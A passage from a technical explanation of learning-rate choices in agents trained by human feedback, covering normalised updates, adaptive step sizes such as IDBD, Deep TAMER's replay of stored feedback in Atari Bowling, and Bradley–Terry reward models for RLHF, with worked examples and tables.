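This is the earlier noise floor with αB in place of α. The quantity that matters is therefore αB, the learning rate times the squared length of the features, which is the fraction of a sample's error removed by an update on that sample. Setting the learning rate close to the stability limit is a bad choice, because at αB = 1.9 the updates are still stable but the noise floor is 19σ², far worse than the error from copying the latest label.

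In Tetris, this fraction varies greatly between placements. The figures below are for the 21 raw features and the learning rate of 0.01 from the earlier Tetris example.

| Placement | ‖x‖² | Fraction of the error removed at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Long bar laid flat in the middle of an empty board | 7 | 7% |
| Square piece in the middle of an empty board | 20 | 20% |
| Long bar upright in the middle of an empty board | 64 | 64% |
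| Long bar dropped into a four-deep gap at the edge, clearing four rows | 176 | 176% |

The last placement lowers nine columns by four blocks each, which alone contributes 144 to ‖x‖². A press on it would overshoot by 76% of the original error. A rate that seems small is therefore slow for some placements and close to the stability limit for others, such as this one, where the limit is 2/176 ≈ 0.011.

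### Scaling the features and normalising the step

Dividing the step by ‖x‖² removes this variation. The normalised update is

w ← w + η(h − w·x)x / ‖x‖²

Dividing the step by ‖x‖² makes each update remove the same fraction η of the sample's error. With η = 0.1, the errors on the flat bar and the four-row clear both shrink by 10%. The update is stable for η between 0 and 2 and doesn't overshoot if η is at most 1. Programmers usually add a small constant to ‖x‖² so that the division doesn't produce a huge step when the features are close to zero.

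*Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) traces this rule to Nagumo and Noda in 1967 and extends it to neural networks. The method first sets how much an update should change the prediction, then calculates the learning rate that would approximately produce that change. The researchers tested it on agents that learned from each new experience once and then discarded it. These agents often performed about as well as agents that stored and reused their experience, and one setting worked across all the tasks in a benchmark family, although a few tasks improved with further tuning. Performance remained competitive when the researchers removed most of the other stabilising components, which suggests that step size mattered most. The tasks had a programmed reward and ran for millions of steps, so the results suggest the rule is stable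 but don't show how well it learns from a few hundred presses.

The normalised update makes large weight changes when the features are small. Suppose x = (0.1, 0), the prediction error is 1 and η is 0.1. The first weight must change by 1 to change this prediction by 0.1, and the prediction for (1, 0) also changes by 1. A mistaken press on a placement with tiny features can therefore badly distort the predictions for other placements. Sharifnassab and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a simple cap on the learning rate.

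*Overshooting-bounded gradient descent*, a related method, uses such a cap by lowering α whenever it exceeds 1/(κ·max(|δ|, 1)·‖z‖₁) (*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, 2026). Here δ is the prediction error, κ is a constant the programmer chooses, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in a fading record of recent gradients. For a linear model without that record, z is x. The absolute changes to the weights in one update add up to at most 1/κ, however large the error. This would limit the effect of a trainer who hits the key ten times in a row.

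Neither method corrects for differences in scale between features. Suppose one feature typically has size 1 and another size 10, and the two vary independently around zero. Their average squares are 1 and 100, so an average update multiplies the error in the first weight by 1 − α and the error in the second by 1 − 100α. A rate of 0.01 corrects the second weight at once but takes 230 labels to remove 90% of the error in the first. Normalising shrinks both changes by the same factor, so for x = (1, 10) about 99% of the correction to the prediction still comes from the second weight. Dividing the second feature by 10 solves the problem. This is probably why Knox and Stone got better results after bringing their features into similar ranges.

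### Rates that fall over time

A constant rate can't be both fast at the start and precise at the end, so an obvious remedy is to lower it during training. Robbins and Monro's conditions state how quickly it may fall:

Σαₜ = ∞ and Σαₜ² < ∞

The first condition lets the learner move any distance from a bad starting point, and the second makes the noise eventually die out. A rate of 1/k for the k-th label satisfies both and, with a single feature that always equals 1, produces the average of the labels. Dabney (2014) warns in *Adaptive Step-Sizes for Reinforcement Learning* that convergence in the limit can still be very slow. If the feature always equals 0.316 instead, its square is 0.1, so each update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1/k, and nearly half of the initial error remains after a thousand labels.

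The conditions also assume a stable trainer. The next table shows the expected squared error when the trainer's value stays fixed and when it drifts with q = 0.01, with an initial error of 1 and σ = 1 in both cases.

| Learning rate | Stable, 20 labels | Stable, 100 labels | Stable, 1,000 labels | Drifting, 20 labels | Drifting, 100 labels | Drifting, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
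| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1/k | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 3.34 |
| 1/k until it reaches 0.1, then 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.109 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

With a stable trainer, 1/k is the best rule in every column. With a drifting trainer, the error of the 1/k rule eventually grows by about q/3 per label, because the rate keeps falling while the target keeps moving. After a thousand labels, it is by far the worst rule in the table.

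Lowering the rate and then holding it above zero works in both cases. In the one-feature stream, the rate that minimises the error after the next update is

α = M / (M + σ²)

where M is the current expected squared error. The learner should move a long way when its prediction is less certain than the label, and only a little when it is more certain. If the learner knows nothing at first and q = 0.01, this rule gives 1, 0.50, 0.34, 0.26 and so on, levelling off at 0.095. The last row of the table is a simple imitation of it.

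Sahu and colleagues prove a similar result for more general problems. Their learner starts at a high rate and halves the distance to a positive target rate at the start of each new stage. With one constant feature and a target of 0.1, the stages use rates of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15. The last three stages take 10, 14 and 19 labels, which is short enough for most training sessions.

### Averaging the weights

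The learner can also keep a high constant rate and average the weights it passes through. The updates stay fast, and the average smooths out the jitter. With α = 0.1 and a stable trainer, the latest weight has an expected squared error of 0.053 once the initial error has gone. The average of the last 100 weights has an error of about 0.009, close to that of averaging 100 labels. The program needs only one extra running total per weight.

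This method also assumes a stable trainer. With q = 0.01, the averaged weight has an error of about 0.43, compared with 0.105 for the latest weight, because most of the weights in the average are out of date. A shorter average is less affected by drift but removes less noise.

Momentum carries part of each step over into the next, which smooths the updates instead of the weights. Many programmers use it to reduce noise, but Sahu and colleagues show that under drift it adds a lag, which grows without limit as the carried-over fraction β approaches 1. They also prove a lower bound, which shows that tuning the learning rate can't remove this disadvantage when drift dominates.

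### A separate rate for every feature

A trainer may have a fixed opinion about holes and a changing one about tall columns. The weight for holes then needs a low rate and the weight for height a higher one. In 1992, Sutton proposed an algorithm that learns these rates from the stream itself, called Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (IDBD). It keeps a trace mᵢ of the recent changes to each weight and, after each label with prediction error δ, makes these updates:

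βᵢ ← βᵢ + θδxᵢmᵢ

αᵢ ← e^βᵢ

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢδxᵢ

mᵢ ← (1 − αᵢxᵢ²)⁺mᵢ + αᵢδxᵢ

The exponential keeps every rate positive, and the plus sign means that a negative value in the brackets is replaced with zero. The constant θ controls how fast the rates change. If the latest error pushes a weight in the same direction as its recent changes, the earlier steps were too small and the rate rises. If it pushes the weight back, they were too large and the rate falls.

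Suppose a model has one constant feature, with w = 0, α = 0.1 and θ = 1. A first label of +1 moves w to 0.1 and sets the trace to 0.1. If the next label is also +1, the error is 0.9 and β rises by 0.09, which raises the learning rate α to 0.109. If the next label is −1, the error is −1.1 and β falls by 0.11, which lowers α to 0.09.

Degris and colleagues tested this on a linear model with 20 features. The correct weights for 15 of them were always 0. The other five were +1 or −1, and one of the five switched sign every 20 samples. IDBD learned low rates for the constant weights and high rates for the others, and did as well as a learner given the right rates for the constant weights and the best common rate for the rest.

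RMSProp and Adam, two standard methods in deep learning, did slightly worse than a single constant rate. Both divide each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. All 20 features had the same variance and shared the same prediction error, so the gradients were similar in size and every weight got nearly the same rate.

On a one-feature stream like the one above, RMSProp changed the learning rate in the wrong direction. When the target started to drift faster, the errors grew, so RMSProp divided by a larger number and took smaller steps when larger ones would have helped. IDBD tracked the best rate closely.

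*Adapt or Forget* (Sahu, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to Adam when noise is the main problem. It compares theoretical upper bounds on the tracking errors of Adam and plain gradient descent, and finds that Adam's can be smaller when noise dominates, while plain gradient descent's can be smaller when drift does. Upper bounds don't prove which method is better in a given case, but its simulations showed the same pattern. Adam might therefore suit a trainer who presses inconsistently but has stable standards, and plain gradient descent might suit one whose standards change quickly.

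Other adaptive methods suit different kinds of trainer. AdaGrad, as Dabney describes it, divides the learning rate by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. Because this sum never shrinks, the rates can only fall, which suits a stable trainer. Variance-based stochastic gradient descent uses the ratio of the squared average gradient to the average squared gradient. For one constant feature, this ratio is e²/(e² + σ²), where e is the current error, so the method approximates the best rate M/(M + σ²) and can raise the rate again when the trainer's value changes.

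IDBD's main weakness is that θ also needs tuning. When Degris and colleagues changed the size of the target weights from 0.1 to 10, the best θ shifted by five orders of magnitude. A programmer who gives each press a value of 10 instead of 1 could have the same problem. Autostep, a 2012 successor, scales the changes to the rates by their recent maximum and keeps the sum of αᵢxᵢ² at or below 1, so an update can't overshoot. *MetaOptimize* (2024) describes a more general framework that includes IDBD as a special case.

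The greatest obstacle to using these methods with human reward is the small amount of data. The 20-feature test ran for 200,000 steps, and in the one-feature test the speed of the drift changed only once every 50,000 steps. A trainer who gives 300 labels may not provide enough evidence to fit 21 weights, let alone 21 learning rates. These methods make more sense when an agent learns from one person for months, or when a programmer uses many trainers' recorded sessions to set the rates in advance.

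### A few hundred labels

Most of this theory describes long-run behavior, but a training session yields between a few tens of labels and about a thousand, so the initial error can matter more than the noise floor or the drift. Suppose the trainer's value drifts slowly, with q = 0.0001 and σ = 1. The best long-run rate is then about 0.01. But if the initial error is 1 and the session ends after 100 labels, a learner with that rate has an expected squared error of 0.14, compared with 0.053 for a rate of 0.1. The lower rate would give the smaller error only in a much longer session.

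With more features, learning takes longer still. Suppose the feature vectors all have the same length, point in every direction equally often, and the labels contain no noise. An update that removes a fraction η of the error on its own sample corrects the weights in only one of d directions. On average, it therefore multiplies the squared distance from the right weights by

1 − η(2 − η)/d

With 21 features, removing 90% of the distance takes nearly 5,000 labels at η = 0.01, about 510 at η = 0.1 and 127 at η = 0.5. Even at η = 1, where each update fits the new label exactly, it takes 95. Real Tetris features overlap, so the agent would learn some combinations of weights faster than this and others more slowly.

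Knox and Stone count on the agent to rank actions correctly even if a small learning rate never brings the model to the trainer's true values. But ranking two similar actions depends on small differences between predictions, which take the longest to learn. A small learning rate therefore tends to produce an agent that avoids obvious mistakes but can't choose reliably between two decent actions.

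### Why the Tetris agent stopped improving

The Tetris agents peaked at about 66 lines per game, although other programs cleared hundreds of thousands with the same features. Knox and Stone think the constant learning rate was the likely reason. They call their analysis informal and support it with results from other learners. Q-learning and Sarsa, two reinforcement learning methods that also make incremental updates, have repeatedly failed at Tetris. When Knox and Stone tried Sarsa(λ) with a very small learning rate, it cleared only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. The other successful learners they reviewed all collected data for several games, sometimes as many as 500, before each update.

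The noise floor would explain such a ceiling, because a constant learning rate keeps the weights moving around their best values, and each press can reverse the order of two placements with similar predictions. Batch methods average over thousands of placements before changing the weights. The uneven step sizes may have made the problem worse if the Tetris agent used raw features, since presses on some placements would have moved its predictions about 25 times as far as presses on others.

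The comparison with Sarsa is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because Sarsa could fail for reasons that don't affect TAMER. Sarsa has to estimate all future reward, and its targets depend on its own changing predictions, whereas a TAMER agent only has to predict the next press.

Knox and Stone also offer a rival explanation. The linear model may be able to represent a policy that clears hundreds of thousands of lines, but not an accurate reward function. The cross-entropy method searches only for weights that choose good placements, whatever the sizes of the resulting scores. The squared-error update fits the same 21 weights to the sizes of the trainer's signals. If no linear function can match those sizes well, reducing a large error on a terrible placement may put two good placements in the wrong order. In that case, even the best least-squares fit would play badly, and changing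 the learning rate would not help.

Results from policy iteration are evidence against a strong version of this view. It fitted a linear function to expected future score, using the features that Knox and Stone borrowed, and reached 3,183 lines per game, so a linear fit to numerical targets can support play far above 66 lines. But the rival explanation remains possible, because a trainer's presses may be harder to fit than a game's score, and policy iteration started from weights that already cleared about 30 lines.

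Later results don't settle the question either. The online TAMER agents that Li and colleagues studied also made incremental updates but cleared far more lines, so such updates don't limit agents to about 66 lines. Those agents used richer features, which is consistent with the original model being too limited, but they also trained for longer.

The labels may also have limited the agents. There were few labels, and an average player's judgements may not contain enough information for expert play. With recorded presses, a researcher could test this directly by fitting the same 21 weights to one trainer's presses, once by least squares and once by averaging the weights from the incremental updates, and letting both versions play without the trainer. If both played much better than the original agent, its constant learning rate had limited it. If neither did, the cause was more likely the model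 or the labels.

### Choosing a learning rate

Trying out learning rates on people is expensive, because every trial needs a new session and the trainer gets better with practice. A programmer can do most of the work with recorded labels:

1. **Fix the scale.** Bring the features into similar ranges and use the normalised update, so that the rate η is the fraction of the error removed from each sample. Keep η at or below 1.
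2. **Count the labels.** Record a trial session to see how many labels n a trainer gives. To remove about 90% of the initial error with d features, η(2 − η) should be at least about 4.6d/n. For 21 features and 300 labels, this gives η ≈ 0.18. If 4.6d/n is greater than 1, no learning rate is high enough, and the programmer should use fewer features or refit on the stored labels.
3. **Measure noise and drift.** Compare labels that the trainer gave to the same kind of action at different times. If the trainer's value follows a random walk, two labels that are k labels apart have an expected squared difference of 2σ² + kq. If neighbouring labels differ by about 2 on this measure and labels 100 apart by about 3, then σ² is 1, q is 0.01 and the long-run rate is √q/σ = 0.1. A steady trend in one direction calls for a higher rate.
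4. **Start with the higher of the two rates.** If the rate from step 2 is higher, use it until the model has caught up with the trainer, then lower it to the rate from step 3 and hold it there. Let it fall towards zero only if the labels show no drift.
5. **Replay the recordings.** Run the learner through the saved labels at several rates, predicting each label before the update. In the one-feature example, the average squared prediction error would be 1.51 at α = 0.01, 1.11 at 0.1 and 1.35 at 0.5, but 1.13 at 0.05 and 1.14 at 0.2. A replay can therefore rule out very bad rates but needs many labels to separate similar ones. If two rates are about equally accurate, choose the one that more often ranks praised actions above criticised ones.
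6. **Test the choice with a person.** A recording can't show how the trainer would have reacted to a different agent. If the agent keeps repeating a move after several criticisms, raise the rate. If one stray press undoes behaviour that the trainer had already taught, lower it. Once the trainer is satisfied, stop the updates and save the weights.

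## Deep TAMER on Atari Bowling: a neural network and stored feedback

The linear models so far have relied on features that a programmer chose, such as holes and column heights. For many tasks nobody has such a list, and the agent receives only the image that the trainer sees. Knox and Stone used linear models in their experiments, but they pointed out in 2009 that a multi-layer neural network could also serve as the reward model, since it can learn from one label at a time and adapt when the labels change. In 2018, researchers built a version with a neural network, called Deep TAMER, and tested it on the Atari game Bowling.

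In Atari Bowling, the player moves a figure up or down to choose where to release the ball, then bowls. As the ball rolls toward the pins, the player can make it spin up or down once. The agent chooses one of four actions (up, down, bowl or no action) about 20 times a second.

### From 51,200 pixels to 100 numbers

Deep TAMER's input is the two latest greyscale images of the screen, which together show where the ball is and which way it is moving. Each has 160 × 160 pixels, so the input has 51,200 numbers.

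A linear model that used each pixel as a feature would generalize badly from this input. An update on image x changes the prediction for another image x′ by x·x′/‖x‖² times the change in the prediction for x. Most of the screen never changes, so if two images differ only in the position of the ball, this ratio might be 0.98. Feedback about one ball position would then change the prediction for every other position by almost as much.

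A linear model also can't represent how features combine. Let b be +1 if the ball is high on the screen and −1 if it is low, and let p describe the last standing pin in the same way. Letting the ball roll straight is good (+1) if b and p match and bad (−1) if they don't. The best linear fit to the four combinations predicts 0 for all of them.

Before any trainer takes part, Deep TAMER trains an encoder, a neural network that reduces the two images to 100 numbers, together with a decoder that tries to rebuild the images from those numbers. This training uses images from a program that played at random and minimizes the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. Deep TAMER then keeps the encoder fixed and trains only a small network on top of it, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each action. The small network has 100 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 4 = 1,920 weights,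 plus 36 constants if every unit has one.

Pre-training needs no human labels, but its goal of reconstructing the screen differs from the trainer's goal. A ball that covers 4 × 4 pixels takes up 0.06% of the image, so an encoder could leave it out and still allow an almost perfect reconstruction. Pre-training also requires the random player to reach the kinds of situation that matter later. That is easy in Bowling, where even a random player keeps bowling, but would be harder in a game with many stages.

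### The update rule for a network

Let Ĥ(s, a) be the network's prediction and θ all its adjustable weights. The loss on one signal h is again half the squared error, so the update is

θ ← θ + α(h − Ĥ(s, a))∇Ĥ(s, a)

This is the Tetris rule with the gradient of the network's output in place of x, which is the gradient of w·x.

In a network, the gradient depends on the current weights. For example, a network with a single hidden unit might predict v × max(0, ux). If x = 1, u = 0.5 and v = 0.4, the prediction is 0.2, so a signal of 1 gives an error of 0.8. The derivative of the prediction is vx = 0.4 with respect to u and ux = 0.5 with respect to v. With α = 0.1, u rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4 to 0.532 and v rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 to 0.44. The new prediction is 0.234.

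If u and v both started at zero, both rates would be zero and the network would never learn. Programmers therefore start networks with small random weights, whereas Knox and Stone's linear models started with all weights at zero.

The predictions for the four actions in Deep TAMER also share the hidden layers. Feedback about "bowl" changes units that the predictions for "up" and "down" use, so learning about one action can damage what the network has learned about another. This interference makes it more useful to keep old feedback.

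### An immediate update and a replayed one

Deep TAMER stores every signal in a feedback replay buffer, along with the recent steps it might refer to. It updates the network on two occasions:

1. When the trainer gives a new signal, it makes an update on that signal.
2. Every 10 time steps, it draws stored signals at random and makes an update on them.

The developers observed about one feedback signal every 25 steps. In 100 steps, the network therefore gets about 4 immediate updates and 10 replayed ones, for a total 3.5 times what it would get from the new signals alone. A 15-minute session has about 18,000 steps and 1,800 replayed updates. The developers reported around 1,000 signals per session, though one every 25 steps would give 720.

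Both kinds of update use the average gradient over a small batch. To build a replayed batch, the program draws several signals and, for each one, includes every step that has some credit for it. Drawing signals from different moments also breaks up the runs of nearly identical images that a live game produces, so the batches are closer to the random samples that most convergence theory assumes.

The developers added replay because the network has many weights to learn in a short session. They kept the immediate update so that each signal would affect the agent's behaviour straight away. If the store holds 500 signals and each batch draws 10 of them, replay alone would take an average of about 50 updates to reach a new signal, which is 500 steps or 25 seconds. In the meantime, a trainer who had just punished a bad roll might see the agent repeat it.

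Replaying stored feedback lets the network learn more from each feedback signal, but it adds no new information. With about 1,000 signals and nearly 2,000 weights, repeated updates could also fit the network to the trainer's mistakes.

### One signal, many steps

Deep TAMER gives each recent step credit from a delay distribution, as in Mountain Car, but uses it differently. Let Ĥᵢ be the prediction for step i and cᵢ its credit. The earlier rule compares the signal with a single weighted average, and its loss is ½(h − Σcᵢ Ĥᵢ)². Deep TAMER compares the signal with each step separately and weights the squared errors by credit:

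½ Σ cᵢ(h − Ĥᵢ)²

Suppose two steps each have a credit of 0.5, the model predicts 2 for the first and 0 for the second, and the trainer gives a signal of 1. The average prediction is 1, so the error under the earlier rule is 0 and the weights don't change. Under the pairwise loss, the error is −1 for the first step and +1 for the second. If each prediction has its own weight and α is 0.1, the predictions move to 1.95 and 0.05.

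The two losses are closely related. When the credits add up to 1,

Σ cᵢ(h − Ĥᵢ)² = (h − Σcᵢ Ĥᵢ)² + Σ cᵢ(Ĥᵢ − Σcⱼ Ĥⱼ)²

The extra term is the credit-weighted variance of the predictions. The pairwise loss is therefore the earlier loss plus a penalty for predicting different rewards for steps that share a signal.

This penalty can make the agent rank actions in the wrong order. Suppose the trainer's value is +1 for action A, −1 for action B and −0.5 for action C. B always occurs next to A with equal credit, and the trainer aims half of the signals at each. The signals for B's steps then average 0, so the pairwise loss brings the prediction for B to 0. If C occurs alone, the prediction for C settles at −0.5, and the agent prefers B to C although the trainer thinks B is worse. The earlier rule can avoid this mistake if A sometimes occurs alone. It learns +1 for A from the signals for those steps,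 and an average of 0 for A and B then implies −1 for B.

The pairwise loss also has advantages. It gives every candidate step a target, whereas the earlier rule constrains only their average and can leave the individual predictions near their random starting values. It also suits a trainer judging a whole roll rather than a single moment. This may matter a great deal in Bowling because the credit window is long. According to *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), Deep TAMER assumed a delay uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 4 seconds. At 20 steps a second, one signal labels about 76 steps. With a signal every 25 steps, each step gets about three labels, which may disagree.

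### The Bowling experiment

Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents. They each played two games first, so that the researchers could record their own scores, and then practised giving feedback for 10 minutes. After the practice, the experimenter reset the agent, and the trainer taught it from the beginning for 15 minutes. Five other training runs, with one trainer each, used the original TAMER with a linear model on the same images.

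The average Deep TAMER agent passed the trainers' average score after 7 minutes. After 15 minutes it also passed the score of a professional game tester from an earlier study. All nine agents did at least as well as their own trainers, and six did better. The linear agents didn't learn a useful policy.

Two reinforcement learning algorithms that learned from the game score, Double DQN and A3C, also failed to learn Bowling in 15 minutes. In earlier results, they still failed after 50 to 100 million steps. At 20 steps a second, 50 million steps would take about 29 days. The score in Bowling arrives long after the actions that earned it, while a trainer can judge a roll as soon as its direction is clear.

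An agent can outplay its trainer because judging a roll is easier than producing one. A person may see that releasing the ball slightly lower would hit more pins, but be unable to time the key presses precisely enough to do it. However, the trainers set a low standard, since each one's score came from two games played just after learning the rules. The agents' scores also fluctuated during training, so the exact minute when an agent passed its trainer is not very meaningful.

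Deep TAMER worked far better than linear TAMER on images, but the comparison doesn't show which part was responsible, because Deep TAMER had a pre-trained encoder, a nonlinear network, replay and a different loss. The developers think the linear agents failed because their model was linear, which is plausible, but the learning rate could also have been a problem. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and their average square is 0.1, then ‖x‖² is 5,120 and a one-sample update with full credit is stable only below α ≈ 0.0004. The rate of 0.01 that Knox and Stone suggested for Tetris would overshoot by far.

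A linear model on the encoder's 100 outputs would test whether the agent needs a nonlinear network. With so few features, recursive least squares could also refit the linear model after every signal. To test replay, researchers could train the full network with immediate updates only. For a fair comparison, they would repeat each new signal enough times to match Deep TAMER's number of updates. Otherwise, Deep TAMER might perform better just because it makes more updates.

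### When stored labels go out of date

Deep TAMER never discards feedback. If the trainer's standards change, the old labels stay in the store and replay keeps drawing them.

Suppose again that a trainer gives an action +1 100 times and then starts giving it 0. Assume for simplicity that the model predicts a single number and uses the same learning rate for immediate and replayed updates. Each new signal brings one immediate update towards 0 and an average of 2.5 replayed updates towards the average of the replayed labels. If the prediction keeps up as the mix of replayed labels changes, it stays on average near 2.5/3.5 times the fraction of those labels that are old, so it falls below 0.5 once new labels make up 30% of the replayed labels.

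| Updates | New ratings needed to bring the prediction below 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Replay of all labels, no immediate updates | About 100 |
| Replay of all labels plus immediate updates, as in Deep TAMER | About 43 |
| The same, but a label's chance of being drawn halves every 50 signals | About 20 |
| The same, but the store keeps only the last 50 labels | About 15 |

The immediate update more than halves the delay, although Deep TAMER includes it for a different reason. The one-sample learner with α = 0.1 needed only 7, but with more noise.

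Sampling recent labels more often is a simple remedy. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of it for language models that learn by trial and error. Each stored episode has a priority that decays with age, and when the store is full, it drops the entry with the lowest remaining priority. Recomputing 100,000 priorities takes 50 to 100 milliseconds in the background, so the time needed for 1,000 human signals would be negligible. Limiting the size of the store has a similar effect. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the size of a replay buffer as an effective half-life for old data and reports that performance can change considerably with buffer size.

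Neither work tested these methods on human reward. If the trainer's standards haven't changed, keeping only 50 labels discards most of the evidence for fitting nearly 2,000 weights. Many replay systems also favour samples with large errors. That would be risky with a human trainer, because a mistaken press produces a large error, and the program would replay it more often than correct presses.

Old labels may have done little harm in Bowling. *Pref-GUIDE* reports that inconsistent ratings of similar behaviour were less obvious in its version of Bowling than in its two maze games. It attributes this to Bowling's shorter rolls and fairly static images.

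### Real-time feedback since Deep TAMER

In *CREW* (2024), Zhang, Ji and Chen tested Deep TAMER with a much larger group. CREW is a platform for experiments with people and AI agents, and 50 people used it to train agents in Bowling and two maze games, Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek. In its version of Bowling, a roll is defined by three continuous numbers: the release position, the distance before the ball starts to curve, and the direction of the curve. An agent can't compare every combination, so the researchers added a second network, called an actor, that learns to propose the action with the highest predicted feedback.

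This version, c-Deep TAMER, keeps both kinds of update. Each new feedback signal triggers one gradient step for the reward model and one for the actor, and at regular intervals both networks also take a step on a random batch of stored feedback. It weights all time steps within the credit window equally, which is nearly the same as weighting them by credit when the feedback delay is uniformly distributed.

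The order of these steps matters because the networks are trained on different objectives. CREW's *Algorithm Example* combines these into one, the reward model's error minus its predicted reward. If a programmer minimized this over all the weights at once, the reward model could lower it by predicting too much reward. With a squared error, it would overestimate every label by 0.5. The algorithm in the 2024 paper avoids this by updating the reward model only on the error and the actor only on the predicted reward.

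After 5 minutes of training in Bowling, agents trained by the 15 people with the best cognitive test scores beat standard reinforcement learning by an average of 10 points. This is a much smaller advantage than in 2018, when the competing algorithms learned almost nothing. CREW's version of the game is easier for reinforcement learning because it reduces a roll to three numbers and gives a reward after each roll. In Hide-and-Seek, c-Deep TAMER did no better than reinforcement learning.

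In GUIDE, from the same laboratory, the trainer hovers the mouse over a scale, which gives a rating at every decision step. The program shifts the ratings back by a fixed delay instead of dividing credit. The researchers tried the system themselves and chose a delay of 2 seconds for Bowling and 1 second for the maze games. The program adds each rating to the game's own reward and trains the agent on the total with an ordinary reinforcement learning method, without making a separate update for each signal. The example command that CREW provides for Bowling collects 120 frames at a time and specifies 30 training batches of 120 samples. If the program runs all 30 batches after each collection, it uses each frame about 30 times on average.

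When training the network that later replaces the person, the researchers hold out one in five trajectories and stop when the error on them no longer improves, which protects against memorizing mistaken ratings. This can't correct for changes in people's criteria, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge are common during training, yet their model assumes a fixed rating for each state and action.

In the maze games, GUIDE's agents had success rates up to 50 percent higher than c-Deep TAMER's among the 15 trainers with the best test scores. In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. GUIDE's agents also received the game's reward and more detailed feedback, so the maze results don't show that fixed delays or batch updates are better. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classes TAMER and Deep TAMER as "reward replacement" because predicted human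 reward replaces the task's reward, whereas GUIDE's agents could use both.

Stored feedback from several people raises a problem similar to drift, because two trainers can give the same behaviour different labels. *Pref-GUIDE* trains a separate reward model for each of 50 people, has every model compare the stored behaviours, and uses the average of the models' votes as the new label. Agents trained this way did about as well with all 50 people as with the 15 best scorers, and in the two maze games they beat agents trained on a reward designed by experts. A single model trained on everyone's pooled feedback did better in Bowling but not in the maze games, where conflicting labels probably did more harm.

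Recent work on robots often replaces key presses with interventions, in which a person takes over the controls. *OHP-RL* (2026) keeps one store for the robot's general experience and another for interventions. It draws from both at every update, so a few human corrections aren't lost among thousands of ordinary steps. The updates move the robot's policy towards the person's action and away from the one it replaced. The same design could help Deep TAMER adapt when the trainer's standards change, if one store held recent labels and supplied a fixed share of every batch.

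*EvoHIL* (2026) updates the reward model while a robot learns. The reward model in such systems is usually a classifier that rewards the robot when the task appears complete in camera images. Programmers usually train this classifier beforehand and then leave it unchanged, even when a person's later confirmations reveal its mistakes. EvoHIL uses those confirmations as new labels. It never uses the classifier's own predictions as positive examples, so the classifier isn't trained on its own false successes.

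It also limits how quickly the reward can change by using an exponential moving average, which moves the model in use only part of the way towards the newly trained one at each update. If each update covered a tenth of the remaining distance, the model in use would have made 65% of a lasting change after ten updates. This keeps a few wrong labels from suddenly changing the robot's reward, but a trainer would have to wait longer for a correction to take effect.

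## Reward models for language models: comparisons that arrive one at a time

The Bowling trainers judged one agent's behaviour as it happened. People who help to train language models, which are programs that generate text, usually read a prompt, such as a question, and pick the better of two answers to it. The prompt serves as the state and an answer serves as the action. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn more predicted reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

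A comparison doesn't show how strict the annotator is or how strong the preference is. A harsh annotator who would rate two answers 3 and 5 makes the same choice as a lenient one who would rate them 6 and 8. Someone who barely prefers one answer gives the same label as someone who finds the other useless.

### From a rating to a choice

Let d be the preferred answer's feature vector minus the rejected answer's, and let m be the number of features. A linear reward model with weights w predicts that the preferred answer is better by w·d.

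If a programmer labeled every such gap as 1 and kept the squared error, a model that already predicted a gap of 3 would have a prediction error of −2. The update would then shrink the gap just after a person had confirmed the ranking, which is the same problem as with the mild reprimand in Tetris.

The usual remedy is to predict the probability of the choice. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives the preferred answer a probability of

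σ(w·d), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The logistic function σ turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 into 0.73 and a gap of 3 into 0.95. The loss on one comparison is −log σ(w·d), which is 0.69 if the model gave the observed choice a probability of 0.5, 0.05 if it gave 0.95, and 3.0 if it gave 0.05. The weights with the lowest total loss make the observed choices most probable. These weights are the maximum-likelihood estimate, which replaces the least-squares fit.

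For the one-sample step, write u for w·d. The loss is then log(1 + e^(−u)), and its derivative with respect to u is

−e^(−u) / (1 + e^(−u)) = −(1 − σ(u))

Raising the weight wᵢ by a small amount changes u by dᵢ times that amount, so the gradient is −(1 − σ(w·d))d. Moving against it gives

w ← w + α(1 − σ(w·d))d

Suppose the preferred answer has one more unit of the first feature and one less of the second, so d = (1, −1), and let w start at (0, 0) with α = 0.5. The model gives the choice a probability of 0.5, so the error is 0.5, the step is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1, −1), and the weights become (0.25, −0.25). Now w·d is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. If a second annotator makes the same choice, the error is down to 0.38, so the weights move to about (0.44, −0.44) and the probability rises to 0.71.

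The rule has the same form as the one for ratings, with a few differences in behaviour:

| | Rating | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the model | x | d |
| Prediction | w·x, any number | σ(w·d), between 0 and 1 |
| Error | h − w·x, positive or negative | 1 − σ(w·d), between 0 and 1 |
| Change in the weights | α(h − w·x)x | α(1 − σ(w·d))d |
| Longest possible step | No limit | α times the length of d |
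| Effect of repeating one label | w·x settles at h if α is small enough | w·d keeps growing |

Because the error is always positive, choosing an answer can only raise its score relative to the rejected one's. In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment, an agent abandoned a behaviour after a reward, which could not have happened if its trainer had compared two movements.

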